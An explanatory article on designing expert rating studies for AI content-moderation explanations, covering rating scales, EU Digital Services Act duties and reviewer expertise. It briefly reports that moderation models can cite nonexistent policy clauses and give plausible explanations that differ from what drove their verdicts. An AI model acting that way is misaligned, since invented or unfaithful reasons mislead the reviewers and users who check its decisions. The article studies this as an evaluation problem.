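# Expert rating of model explanations for usefulness and clarity: what Trust and Safety reviewers' judgements can and cannot establish

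## What is being rated, and for whom

In expert rating of model explanations, people who know the task read the reasons an AI system gives for its decisions and score them on a scale for qualities such as usefulness and clarity. In content moderation, the task is to decide whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules, and the experts are reviewers from Trust and Safety, the industry's name for the departments that write and enforce those rules. The method matters more now that language models make many of these decisions, because they can produce a written reason for every one.

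A reviewer usually works through a queue of content that users have reported or software has flagged. The reviewer compares each item with the written policy and enters a verdict such as "violates" or "allowed". Many reviewers work for contractors. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid people at firms such as Accenture to review and remove posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

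*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), describes human effort as having moved from deciding cases to measuring quality, with people re-judging a sample of automated decisions to estimate how often the system was right. People still make some decisions, and Meta (2026) named appeals by users with disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement as examples when it announced its newer moderation systems in March. A reviewer who scores explanations does a variant of this measuring work, judging the system's reasons instead of its verdicts.

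Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). It planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In Meta's tests, the newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. But employees quoted by Dupré in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) describe "skeleton teams" and systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts could be accurate, since the average can improve while errors increase in one language or on one kind of post.

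### How a model applies a written policy

An ordinary moderation classifier learns a category from labelled examples and returns a label or a score. A reasoning model can work from the text of the policy. The best-documented public example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone may download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies the policy when running the model. Developers can therefore change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI has since published some ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

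Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how one software package prompts the model. The policy goes in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. The content follows, and a short added instruction makes the reply end in the word VIOLATION or SAFE. Before that word, the model produces a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text leading up to the answer. Other developers want something more compact. For example, the sample prompt in *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, from the model-hosting company Groq, specifies a violation flag of 0 or 1, a category and a rationale only a few words long.

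A model's verdict can come with two texts, a chain of thought and a short rationale, and people call either one an "explanation". A rating study has to specify which one its reviewers read, because scores for a one-line rationale provide little information about the chain of thought behind it.

Many of the verdicts that need explaining will be wrong. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and was counted as correct on a text only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 percent of texts, the smaller on 43.6 percent, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model, on 52.2 percent. This criterion is harsh, since a model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only about 48 percent. On a set of moderation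 examples that OpenAI published in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9 percent (F1 combines the share of flagged items that violate the policy with the share of violations that the model catches).

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its own Safety Reasoner assesses. If a platform does the same, the explanations available for rating come from content that another system has already flagged as suspicious, which is not a random sample of what people post.

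OpenAI says in the technical report that it did not train the chain of thought towards any particular form, and warns that the text can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. A reviewer may therefore find a confident reference to a clause that is not in the policy.

### One post and two explanations

An invented case helps distinguish the different qualities of an explanation. A platform's policy bans dehumanising people by nationality, but allows users to quote such speech in order to condemn it. A user writes: "A man on my bus shouted that Ruritanians are rats. Nobody said a word. I am ashamed of my city." The model's verdict is "violates", which is wrong because the user repeats the insult only to condemn it.

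Here are two explanations that might accompany this verdict. Explanation A reads: "The post compares Ruritanians, a group defined by nationality, to rats. Comparing people to vermin denies their humanity, which the policy prohibits." Explanation B reads: "Nationality group plus animal word is dehumanising so violates, however it is quote of other man and poster seeming against, exception for condemning maybe applies." A is fluent and B is clumsy, but only B mentions that the exception may apply.

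### Three readers

The reviewer who has to uphold or reverse the verdict already knows the policy and has the post on the screen, but she has little time. She needs to see which words triggered the verdict, which clause they fall under and where the model is most likely to have gone wrong. B is badly written but gives her the last of these, while A gives her almost nothing she could not get from the post and the verdict.

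The user whose post has disappeared is in the opposite position. He knows what he wrote and why, but has probably never read the policy. He needs to learn which rule the platform applied, what in his post broke it, whether a machine made the decision and how to contest it. A would tell him the rule but not the exception, which is the whole basis of his appeal. B includes the exception, if he can find it, but a platform seems unlikely to send a notice that admits so much doubt about its own decision.

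An auditor, inside or outside the company, checks how the system behaves over many decisions, so a single explanation matters little to her. She wants to know whether the model regularly fails to apply the exception for quoted insults. Many explanations like A would be good evidence that it does, provided they report what really led to the verdicts. She also has to worry about independence. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the people who produce a platform's quality figures share a rulebook, a training pipeline and tools with the system they measure, so they can miss errors in the rulebook. The same problem could affect ratings of explanations. If a platform's training had taught its reviewers to forget the exception, they would agree with one another in giving A high scores.

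### What European law requires

For the user, the European Union has set a legal minimum. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, obliges companies that host content to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict it as illegal or as contrary to their terms. The duty covers removal and demotion of posts, limits on payments, and the suspension or closing of accounts. It applies however the company reached its decision, by machine or by hand. There are exceptions for bulk deceptive advertising, for users whose electronic contact details the company does not have, and for orders from public authorities. The statement must contain at least:

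- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed someone's notice or the company's own investigation;
- where applicable, the use of automated means in finding the content or deciding on it;
- the law or the contractual term at issue, with an explanation of why the content conflicts with it;
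- the ways to contest the decision, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court body or a court.

All this must be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and it must reasonably allow the user to make effective use of those ways to contest. In effect, Article 17 requires clarity and usefulness to one reader with one task. It has no separate test of whether an explanation matches how a model works, but it does require the facts "relied on in taking the decision", and a statement built on facts that played no part would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Explanation A would supply the rule and a reason for applying it. It is at least debatable whether it would let the user contest the removal effectively, since he cannot tell from it that an exception exists.

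Actual statements of reasons often fall well short of A. Platforms must send these statements to a public database. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier analysis of 131 million entries, in which 99.8 percent cited a breach of the platform's terms and 99.9 percent of those gave no link to the terms. The stated facts were generally too vague for users to identify what in their content had led to the decision. To address this, Aspromonte and colleagues built a system that took statements from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit, retrieved the passages of each platform's rules that seemed relevant, and had a language model write a fuller explanation. They chose human evaluation because they thought it could capture context and nuance that automated metrics miss.

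Their project also shows that an explanation can be clear while having little connection to the decision it explains. The database does not include the posts, so the system could explain the rule but not why a particular post broke it. A reader might still find such an explanation clear and helpful, even though the model that wrote it had no part in the decision and was given only the platform's brief statement about it.

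The Act's reporting rules, unlike its duty to give reasons, concern verdicts. Article 15 requires yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, along with the number of complaints and reversed decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a template for these reports. Its fields on automated systems cover accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught), and its further examples, such as the false positive rate, all compare verdicts with correct answers. The complaint fields cover the number of decisions upheld and reversed and the median time taken. Neither Article 15 nor these template fields require any measure of explanation quality. A platform must write comprehensible reasons, but these rules do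 not require it to publish evidence that anyone understands them. The Commission encourages companies to add voluntary material, which could include a rating study.

Platforms even have an incentive to give poor explanations. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Act leaves "accuracy" undefined, so a platform may compute it as the share of decisions that were not overturned after a complaint. Users who cannot tell from an explanation that they have a case are less likely to complain, and each justified complaint they don't make improves the platform's accuracy figure. Agarwal and colleagues cite a Commission count of roughly 165 million contested decisions over two years, about 30 percent of which platforms reversed. Nobody can tell from those totals how many more users would have complained if they had received better explanations.

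### Four qualities of an explanation and two of a score

Clarity is how easily a reader can tell what an explanation means, whether or not it is right. A is clearer than B, and leaving out the exception does not make it less clear. A reviewer who gives A a lower clarity score because it is wrong is rating something other than clarity.

Usefulness is how far an explanation helps a specified reader do a specified task. For the reviewer deciding this case, B is more useful because it points her to the exception. Usefulness can be rated or measured, and the two results may disagree. Rated usefulness is the reviewer's opinion, expressed as a score. Measured usefulness is a change in her performance, such as the difference in the share of cases she decides correctly with and without the explanation. A hurried reviewer could give A top marks because it seems polished, and then uphold a removal that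 she would have reversed had she read the post alone.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, which depends heavily on what the reader already knows. A reader who has forgotten the exception will find A convincing, but one who remembers it will not, and may trust B more despite its grammar. This is one reason to ask experienced reviewers.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation states what led the model to its verdict, and even an experienced reader cannot judge that from the text alone. Suppose the model reacted to a nationality next to the word "rats" and gave the exception no weight. Then A is a faithful account of a bad decision, even though it misleads the reviewer, and B expresses a doubt that had no influence on the verdict. Suppose instead that the model did weigh the exception but misclassified the user's disgust as approval. Then A omits a step that mattered,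 and B is somewhat closer to the truth. The reviewer sees the same text in both cases, and researchers have found that convincing explanations from language models often differ from what drove the answer.

The remaining two terms describe the scores. Suppose six reviewers rate usefulness from 1 to 5, giving A scores of 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4 and B scores of 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3. The scores have high reliability if another six reviewers, or the same six a month later, would give similar ones. If A's scores had ranged from 1 to 5 depending on the reviewer, its average would mostly reflect which reviewers were chosen.

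Validity is how far the scores support a particular claim, so it depends on the claim. These twelve scores support the claim that reviewers consider A more useful than B, but not the claim that A leads reviewers to better decisions, which is probably false here. An auditor could not learn from them whether the model takes the exception into account, even if all six reviewers had given identical scores.

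## Choosing the qualities to rate and writing the scale

The question "How useful is this explanation, from 1 to 5?" leaves each reviewer to decide who will use the explanation and for what. One reviewer may rate how well it helps her work through her own queue, another how well it would help a user who reads a notice, and a third how well it is written. Averaging their scores then combines answers to different questions. To prevent this, each question should name a reader, a task and one quality, and each point on the scale should correspond to something a reviewer can find in the text.

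### Writing a question that a reviewer can answer

The usefulness question might read: "You have the post and the policy open and must uphold or reverse this verdict. How well does the explanation show you what to check?" The clarity question might read: "You have to tell a colleague what reason this explanation gives, whether or not you agree with it. How easily can you tell from the text?" Neither question measures how useful the explanation is to the user whose post was removed. Measuring that needs a separate scale, preferably answered by users.

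A rating question can easily name one task while its scale names another. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), a paper on detecting hateful memes, annotators rated how helpful a model's rationale was for understanding why a meme was hateful or benign. The scale, from 0 to 4, describes whether the text could serve as a moderation rationale, with 0 meaning it has no moderation value, 2 that it needs major edits and 4 that it is directly usable. Tying points to an action is a good idea, because a reviewer can picture herself doing it, but issuing a rationale is a different task from understanding a decision. Explanation B, the clumsy one that mentions the exception, could help a reader understand the decision a good deal better and still get only a 2, because nobody could send it out without rewriting it.

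A more common fault is to put several qualities into one question. The otherwise careful codebook in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) has this fault. The study was about how people report illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which expects a report to explain why the content is illegal. The 450 participants, all in Germany, went through a simulated social media feed, chose the provision of German law that an illegal post broke, and wrote their reasons. A third worked unaided, a third saw one provision suggested by an AI system with a short rationale, and the rest saw AI-written arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI advice was wrong, 74 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46 percent of those who saw a single suggestion.

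Two trained coders then rated the participants' explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The coders agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67 for depth of reasoning, 0.69 for overall quality, 0.76 for coverage of the legal elements and 0.82 for "proportionality reasoning". Because people wrote the explanations, with and without AI help, these results do not establish how well the codebook would work on explanations written by a model.

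Proportionality reasoning has the highest agreement but the worst question. Coders judged whether the explanation was "clear, accurate, and legally proportional", which combines three questions in one score. A coder could give a fluent text that misstates the law a 4 for its clarity or a 2 for its legal error. Coders could reach an alpha of 0.82 on such an item because they shared a habit, perhaps scoring accuracy and ignoring the rest, or because the three qualities happened to rise and fall together in these texts.

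The compound question also limits what we can conclude from the study. Sekwenz and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three groups on any of the four qualities. For proportionality reasoning, this could mean that AI help changed nothing, or that it made explanations clearer but less accurate and the two effects cancelled out. There is no sign of such cancelling, but only three separate questions could have ruled it out.

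Two smaller faults are easy to repeat. On the coverage scale, 2 means that the text covers few elements ("1–2"), 3 means about half and 4 means more than half. A text that covers two elements therefore fits both 2 and 3 if the provision has four elements, and both 2 and 4 if it has three. Using either counts or shares throughout would solve this. The paper also prints the overall-quality item both as a question with all five points described and as a statement with only the top point described. A published study should print the exact form its coders saw.

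### Two scales, and what explanations A and B get on them

The table gives a full scale for each of the two questions above. Reviewers should count only words that are in the post and rules that are in the policy, since a model may cite a clause that does not exist.

| Score | Usefulness to a reviewer deciding the case | Clarity to a reviewer restating the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies neither the relevant part of the post nor the rule | Gives no reason that the reader could restate |
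| 2 | Identifies one of the two | Gives a reason, but a key phrase has two possible meanings or contradicts another |
| 3 | Identifies both, but does not address anything that could reverse the verdict | Has only one possible meaning, but leaves out words, links or definitions in several places |
| 4 | Also addresses the exception or fact most likely to reverse the verdict, but only in general terms | As 3, but in one place only |
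| 5 | Also says which facts in the post decide whether it applies | Uses complete sentences and familiar or defined terms, and leaves out no links |

Explanation A gets 3 for usefulness because it identifies the comparison with rats and the rule against dehumanising people but does not mention the exception for condemning such speech. It gets 5 for clarity because its sentences are complete and unambiguous.

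Explanation B gets 5 for usefulness because it identifies the insult and the rule, mentions the exception, and gives the two facts that make the exception relevant: the user is quoting another man and seems to disapprove. It gets 2 for clarity because "poster seeming against" could mean against the insult or against Ruritanians, and a reader cannot be sure whether B endorses the verdict.

The six invented reviewers who scored usefulness without such a scale gave A an average of 4.3 and B an average of 2.3. The new scale reverses that order, although neither text has changed, because the person who wrote it decided that addressing a possible error counts and good prose does not. That decision is defensible for this reader and task, but the researchers have to state it. If explanations like B are later rated "more useful", the result will partly reflect how the scale defines usefulness.

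The reviewers' experience still matters, because only someone who knows the policy can tell which exception is most likely to reverse the verdict. The scale uses the word "addresses" because, if points 4 and 5 required the explanation to express doubt, no explanation for a clearly violating post could score above 3. With this wording, a model can earn a 5 on such a post by pointing out that the user is not quoting anyone.

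Defining the points on the scale by how noticeable a fault is would not work here, because A's fault is an omission, which a reviewer may not notice at all. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) uses this approach to rate spoken descriptions of videos, where a 4 is an error that the audience barely notices and a 1 is an error that breaks the experience. That suits a listener who wants to follow a video.

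The usefulness scale's own weakness is that it assumes a fixed order. An explanation that reads only "The user may be quoting this to condemn it" gets 2 at best because it identifies no rule that the post breaks, even though it could be the most valuable hint a hurried reviewer receives. We can avoid this problem by asking separate yes-or-no questions about whether the explanation identifies the words, whether it identifies the rule, and whether it addresses what could reverse the verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for this format in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* because the scores are more consistent and each can be traced to something present or absent in the text.

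Their results suggest that the yes-or-no format is not enough by itself. They had a language model score chatbot replies to people in crisis and compared its scores with human experts' scores. With five briefly worded yes-or-no criteria, the correlation was 0.15, lower than the 0.27 for a single score from 0 to 5. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers kept the yes-or-no format but gave the model detailed criteria and examples of expert reasoning. Human reviewers may respond differently, but they probably also need the detail.

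Examples can supply it with little effort. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of illustrated teaching material, raters saw one good and one bad explanation for each quality before they started. For moderation, mixed examples like A and B are probably the most instructive, because a text that is good or bad in every respect does not teach raters to separate the qualities.

Whoever writes the scale should also test it on explanations that will not be in the study. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, before 17 practitioners of life cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental effects, rated answers from language models. The researchers changed their list of questions after participants commented on it, and discarded the trial scores. A trial matters even more if a language model drafted the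 scale. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators choosing between pairs of responses were right 92 percent of the time with criteria written by people, but struggled with criteria written by a model.

### Five points or seven, and whether to have a middle

A seven-point scale can record smaller differences than a five-point one, but only if reviewers can tell neighbouring points apart, so each point needs its own description. Researchers often describe only some of the points. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) gave evaluators descriptions of points 1, 3 and 5, and they had to guess what 2 and 4 meant. A ten-point scale in *Judging the Judges* (2026), written for a model judge (a language model that scores texts), has one label for each pair of points, such as "good" for 7 and 8. Because nothing distinguishes a 7 from an 8, the scale effectively has five points, and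 the choice within each pair adds noise.

Overlapping labels are worse. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), three PhD students scored model explanations from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The instructions describe 1 to 3 as very bad, 3 to 5 as "OK, but not good enough", and 5 to 7 as good to very good. A 3 can therefore mean very bad or OK, and a 5 can mean not good enough or good. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the scale.

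Agreement between the students was weak. On overall quality it averaged 0.29 for one dataset and 0.18 for the other, the lowest of the four qualities both times. The overlap may have contributed, and so may the narrow range of scores. On the first dataset, the four systems' average coverage scores lay between 6.67 and 6.75, so the students must rarely have used the lower half of the scale. When almost every text gets a 6 or a 7, small differences of opinion are enough to lower agreement sharply.

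Their coverage item has a further problem because it asked students to judge whether an explanation left out important points "that contribute to the label prediction", when they could not see what had contributed to the model's prediction. That judgement concerns faithfulness, which Sun's introduction distinguishes from how convincing an explanation looks to people.

A five-point scale is a reasonable default for explanations of moderation verdicts, because one can describe five levels that reviewers can recognise. If the trial scores cluster at 4 and 5, making the top descriptions more demanding is better than adding points above them. Three points can be enough when many people rate each text. *EduIllustrate* used only 0, 0.5 and 1, but 20 raters scored every explanation, so the averages could still take many values.

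The argument for an even number of points is that it removes the midpoint, which undecided raters might use to avoid taking a side. Donaldson and colleagues chose four points for this reason, and to avoid overwhelming their practitioners with options. They checked whether individual practitioners always scored high or low, and found no such pattern. But they did not try a five-point version, so their study cannot show that removing the midpoint helped.

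It probably matters most when the midpoint has no defined meaning. On the five-point scale in *Judging the Judges*, a 3 means "neutral", which is an odd description of quality and an easy choice for anyone who is unsure. In the table above, a 3 for usefulness describes a specific kind of explanation, such as A. Without that point, a reviewer would have to overstate or understate what A does. Reviewers who cannot decide should have a separate "cannot judge" option, so that their uncertainty is not recorded as a medium score.

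### Separate scores, an overall score and a cap

Explanation A scores 3 for usefulness and 5 for clarity, an average of 4. Explanation B scores 5 for usefulness and 2 for clarity, an average of 3.5. The average ranks A first, although only B would help the reviewer catch a wrong verdict. Averaging gives clarity and usefulness equal weight, which nobody decided on and which is wrong for this reviewer.

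Asking reviewers for one overall score leaves each of them to decide how much weight to give each quality, and they will not all decide the same way. The label can also mislead readers of the study. Yuan and colleagues told their raters to consider grammar, readability and clarity when scoring "overall quality", and the top band describes perfect grammar and clear language. Someone who sees only the label in a results table would think the score covers much more.

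Asking about each quality separately is safer, although a rater's general impression can still drive all the answers (the halo effect). Raters for *HAVEN* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, saw a separate block for each quality and were instructed to score each one independently and disregard stylistic preference. Some studies collect both ratings of separate qualities and an overall judgement. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), evaluators rated explanations of moderation decisions on fluency, helpfulness and preference. Researchers can use such data to check whether people prefer the texts they find helpful or merely those that read well.

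Sometimes a platform does need a single result, for example to decide which explanations to show to its reviewers. An average is then risky because good scores can hide a fatal one. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation*, deal with this through a cap. They work on short statements of why viewers like or dislike a livestream on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, and score them from 1 to 4 on six qualities:

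- coherence;
- relevance;
- specificity;
- safety;
- polarity consistency, meaning that the text gives a reason for liking when asked for one, or for disliking;
- grounding, meaning that the available material supports its claims.

If a statement scores 2 or lower on relevance, safety, polarity consistency or grounding, its overall score cannot be higher than 2. A statement with 4 on five qualities and 1 on grounding averages 3.5, but its overall score is at most 2. Xiao and colleagues keep only statements with an overall score above 2, so they would exclude this one.

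A cap makes sense when someone has to decide whether to use the text and one failure would make it unusable whatever its other merits. Citing an invented policy clause is a good candidate for a cap. Which qualities should trigger the cap depends on the reader. If a clarity score of 2 limited the overall score to 2, B would fail, and the reviewer would lose the explanation that could have saved her from a mistake. The same cap would be right for a notice to the user, because European law requires the notice to be clear and easily comprehensible. Xiao and colleagues do not let coherence trigger their cap.

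A grounding cap would not catch A either, because every statement in A about the post and the rule is true, and its fault is what it leaves out. A platform that wants to stop such explanations needs a separate question about whether the text omits an exception that the post clearly raises.

Caps also make the result more sensitive to small errors. Suppose an explanation deserves a 3 on each of four capping qualities, and a reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of mistakenly giving a 2 on each. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, so about a third of such explanations would fail by mistake. It is therefore best to use few capping qualities, and ones that reviewers can recognise with little doubt. Reviewers can give only the separate scores, and the analyst can apply the cap afterwards. This preserves the original scores and lets readers see how much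 the cap changed.

### Scoring one explanation or choosing between two

Reviewers can compare two explanations of the same verdict and pick the better one, instead of scoring each separately. They do not need to agree on what a 4 means, and a reviewer's severity, her steady tendency to score lower than others, does not affect the result. A strict reviewer may give an explanation a 3 and a lenient one may give it a 5, but both may still choose it over the other explanation.

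The question needs the same care as before. Reviewers should pick B if asked which explanation better shows them what to check, and A if asked which is easier to understand. If they are asked only which is better, they have to weigh the two qualities themselves, and the study records only which explanation they chose.

Cai and colleagues used paired choice to compare the explanations that their model gave for its scores. Three annotators judged 1,200 pairs, making one overall choice per pair based on sound reasoning, consistency with the score, and references to specific content in the reply. Excluding ties, explanations from the researchers' own method won 65.3 percent of comparisons with those from the single-score method and 82.3 percent with those from the brief yes-or-no criteria. The preferences are clear, but we cannot tell from them which criterion decided the choices or whether the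 winning explanations were good enough to use.

The annotators were also told to ignore surface fluency and whether the score itself was correct. Ignoring fluency would transfer well to moderation, since it might stop reviewers from choosing an explanation for its prose. But ignoring correctness would not, because a reviewer reads the explanation to find out whether the verdict is correct.

Switching between ranking and scoring means rewriting the instructions. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) had annotators rank explanations of fact checks by coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. Yuan and colleagues used the same four qualities for scores from 1 to 7, but their instructions for overall quality still include "Rank the explanations", possibly left over from the ranking format. A rater who follows that literally would compare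 the explanations with one another, while a rater who follows the descriptions would judge each by itself.

The number of paired choices grows quickly as models are added. Comparing every pair of explanations for a post takes 3 choices with three models and 28 with eight, whereas scoring eight explanations singly takes 8 ratings. Paired choice works well for choosing between two models or two prompts, but a platform needs scores on a scale with fixed descriptions to know whether its explanations are good enough to show to reviewers, or whether they have become worse since last month.

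## Choosing reviewers and cases, and running the session

Even with a well-described scale, reviewers need to know the policy and understand how people write, and someone can easily have one skill without the other. To give explanation A only a 3 for usefulness, a reviewer has to know that the policy has an exception for condemning dehumanising speech, and recognise that the man who writes "I am ashamed of my city" is condemning such speech.

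### What "expert" can mean

Studies use the word "expert" for at least four kinds of knowledge, and each qualifies a person to judge different things.

| Someone who knows | can judge whether an explanation | but cannot tell from this knowledge whether |
|---|---|---|
| the platform's policy and how the company applies it | cites the right rule and the exception most likely to reverse the verdict | a slang word in the post is an insult |
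| the language and the community | reads the post correctly, including slang, irony and quotation | the policy forbids what the post says |
| the law | names the right provision and covers what it requires | the post breaks a platform rule that is stricter than the law |
| how language models fail | shows a familiar kind of error, such as an invented clause | the stated reason is the model's real one |

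Policy training may matter less for ordinary verdicts than one would expect. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), two researchers used only the public policy text to label 500 comments that Google's policy raters had already judged. A third researcher helped settle their disagreements. On hate speech, they agreed with the raters on 90 percent of the comments and clearly disagreed on 2 percent. For the other 8 percent, they lacked context that the raters had from seeing the page and the surrounding conversation.

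But the researchers also warned that they themselves were not trained policy raters, and that many permitted comments were offensive or incendiary without breaking the policy. An untrained rater could easily accept an explanation that calls such a comment a violation. It is also easier to agree with a verdict than to notice that an explanation omits an exception.

Reviewers need fairly specific knowledge of the language. In Greek, for example, a word for "sister" is also a slur for gay men. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of Spanish-language videos labelled for sexism. About 60 percent of the videos were in Latin American Spanish, but five of the six annotators were native speakers of the Spanish of Spain and the sixth of Mexican Spanish. They would all have understood the words, but they may have missed some Argentine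 or Chilean jokes.

Legal knowledge can even mislead reviewers when the question is not a legal one. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. The study used the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which is broader than many legal definitions, so a post could count as hate speech and still be lawful. Two legal professionals checked the system's lists of derogatory terms, a task that suited their expertise. But a lawyer who rated the explanations by the standard of criminal law would have marked down many good ones.

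Knowing how models fail is most useful when reviewing many explanations. *GSPR* (2025), a paper on a model that applies safety policies, sorts the model's mistakes into types, including misreading the policy, flagging allowed content, contradicting itself and inventing details. A reviewer who knows these types can look for them and count them.

The best raters for the usefulness scale in the previous section are people who review content under the relevant policy and in the language of the post. If no one has both kinds of knowledge, it is better to divide the questions among raters. A native speaker can check whether the explanation gives the post's meaning correctly, and a policy specialist can then judge the rest.

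### Who has done the rating so far

There are almost no published studies in which employed reviewers score free-text explanations on a quality scale. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues noted that research with real content moderators is scarce. In their experiment, they asked professional moderators which type of explanation they preferred, but did not ask them to grade each explanation. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues had professional reviewers label 1,500 videos, but the models they tested answered only yes or no, so there were no explanations to grade.

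The nearest thing to such a study is probably *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024). It concerns Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers that each set their own rules. The 30 evaluators included server administrators and experts in community moderation. They saw 30 posts, each with the output of several small language models: a score for how well the post complied with the rules, a one-sentence justification and, where applicable, a suggested improvement.

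The evaluators first chose the most appropriate output and then rated only that one, from 0 to 5, so the ratings probably make the models look better than they are. One question was how well the justification fitted the model's own compliance score, so a justification that defended a wrong score well could still be rated highly. Another was how useful the model's "moderation approach" was, which covers the score and the suggestion as well as the justification, so nobody rated the usefulness of the explanation by itself.

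In other studies, the raters were further from the job:

- two undergraduates with a computer science background, in *GSPR*;
- 2,400 survey respondents, in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*;
- 18 members and collaborators of organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety, in the study by Liartis and colleagues;
- three annotators from a team made up mostly of linguists, in the study by De Grazia and colleagues.

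Any of these groups could be the right one for some question. Survey respondents, for example, are good judges of whether an ordinary user would understand a notice. Their ratings are less informative when the claim is about a different reader. The prompt in *MoMoE* (2025) names experienced Reddit moderators as the audience for its explanations, so high scores from students or survey respondents would be very little evidence that such moderators find the explanations useful.

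### What experience does not settle

Experienced moderators sometimes reverse one another. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from five years of public moderation logs in 24 Reddit communities. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of the actions.

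Much of this is people correcting software. In one case, a filter for racist words removed a comment whose writer had cheerfully called himself a "fellow europoor", and moderators later restored it. It is unclear how much is people disagreeing with each other. Alipour and colleagues report that 54 percent of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but also that under 8 percent began and ended with a human action. These figures are very hard to reconcile. If the first is right, cases in which human moderators contradicted one another account for about 7 percent of all actions; if the second is right, they account for about 1 percent.

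Both figures could understate the disagreement, because a case counts as undisputed if nobody reversed the decision, and in many cases a second moderator may never have looked. Researchers should expect to find more disagreement in a rating study, where several reviewers judge every post, than the logs contain.

Disputes were relatively common when a decision depended on the user's intent. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of disputed cases but only 5 percent of undisputed ones, while formatting rules caused few disputes. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as expertise correcting inexperience, but it could also reflect authority, since a new moderator may hesitate to overrule a senior one. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as correct, so their data cannot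 separate the two explanations.

These were volunteers in mostly political communities that had chosen to publish their logs, so a paid team with a single rulebook may disagree less. Still, two reviewers who disagree about whether a post breaks the policy will probably disagree about an explanation supporting the verdict, and hiring more experienced reviewers may not change that.

Reviewers may also be unable to say how they score. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The researchers then edited a language model to imitate each expert. Adding the experts' stated criteria to their background information made the model's predictions less accurate for seven experts, made no difference for one, and improved them for one.

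One explanation is that the experts did not score by the criteria they described. Another is that the fairly small model made poor use of the extra text. Lin and colleagues also had some proposals scored again after about three months. Only 37.5 percent of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. All the percentages they report are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have involved very few scores. Neither result is strong evidence about moderation, but both are good reasons to check how reviewers score instead of relying on their descriptions of it.

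One such check is to include pairs of explanations that differ in a single respect, such as A with and without a sentence about the exception. If a reviewer says she values mention of exceptions but gives both the same usefulness score, either she missed the difference or her real criteria differ from the ones she stated.

Finally, reviewers may have a stake in the result. Those who expect the model to replace them have a reason to score it low, while those who helped train it have a reason to score it high. Researchers can have a stake too. Levi and colleagues, who compared the accuracy and cost of models with those of human reviewers, all work for Zefr, a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable content. Outsiders are not neutral either, since a digital rights group may care most about wrongful removals and an anti-hate group about missed abuse. Researchers can respond by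 recruiting reviewers from more than one of these groups, publishing who they were and whom they work for, and comparing the groups' average scores.

### Choosing the cases

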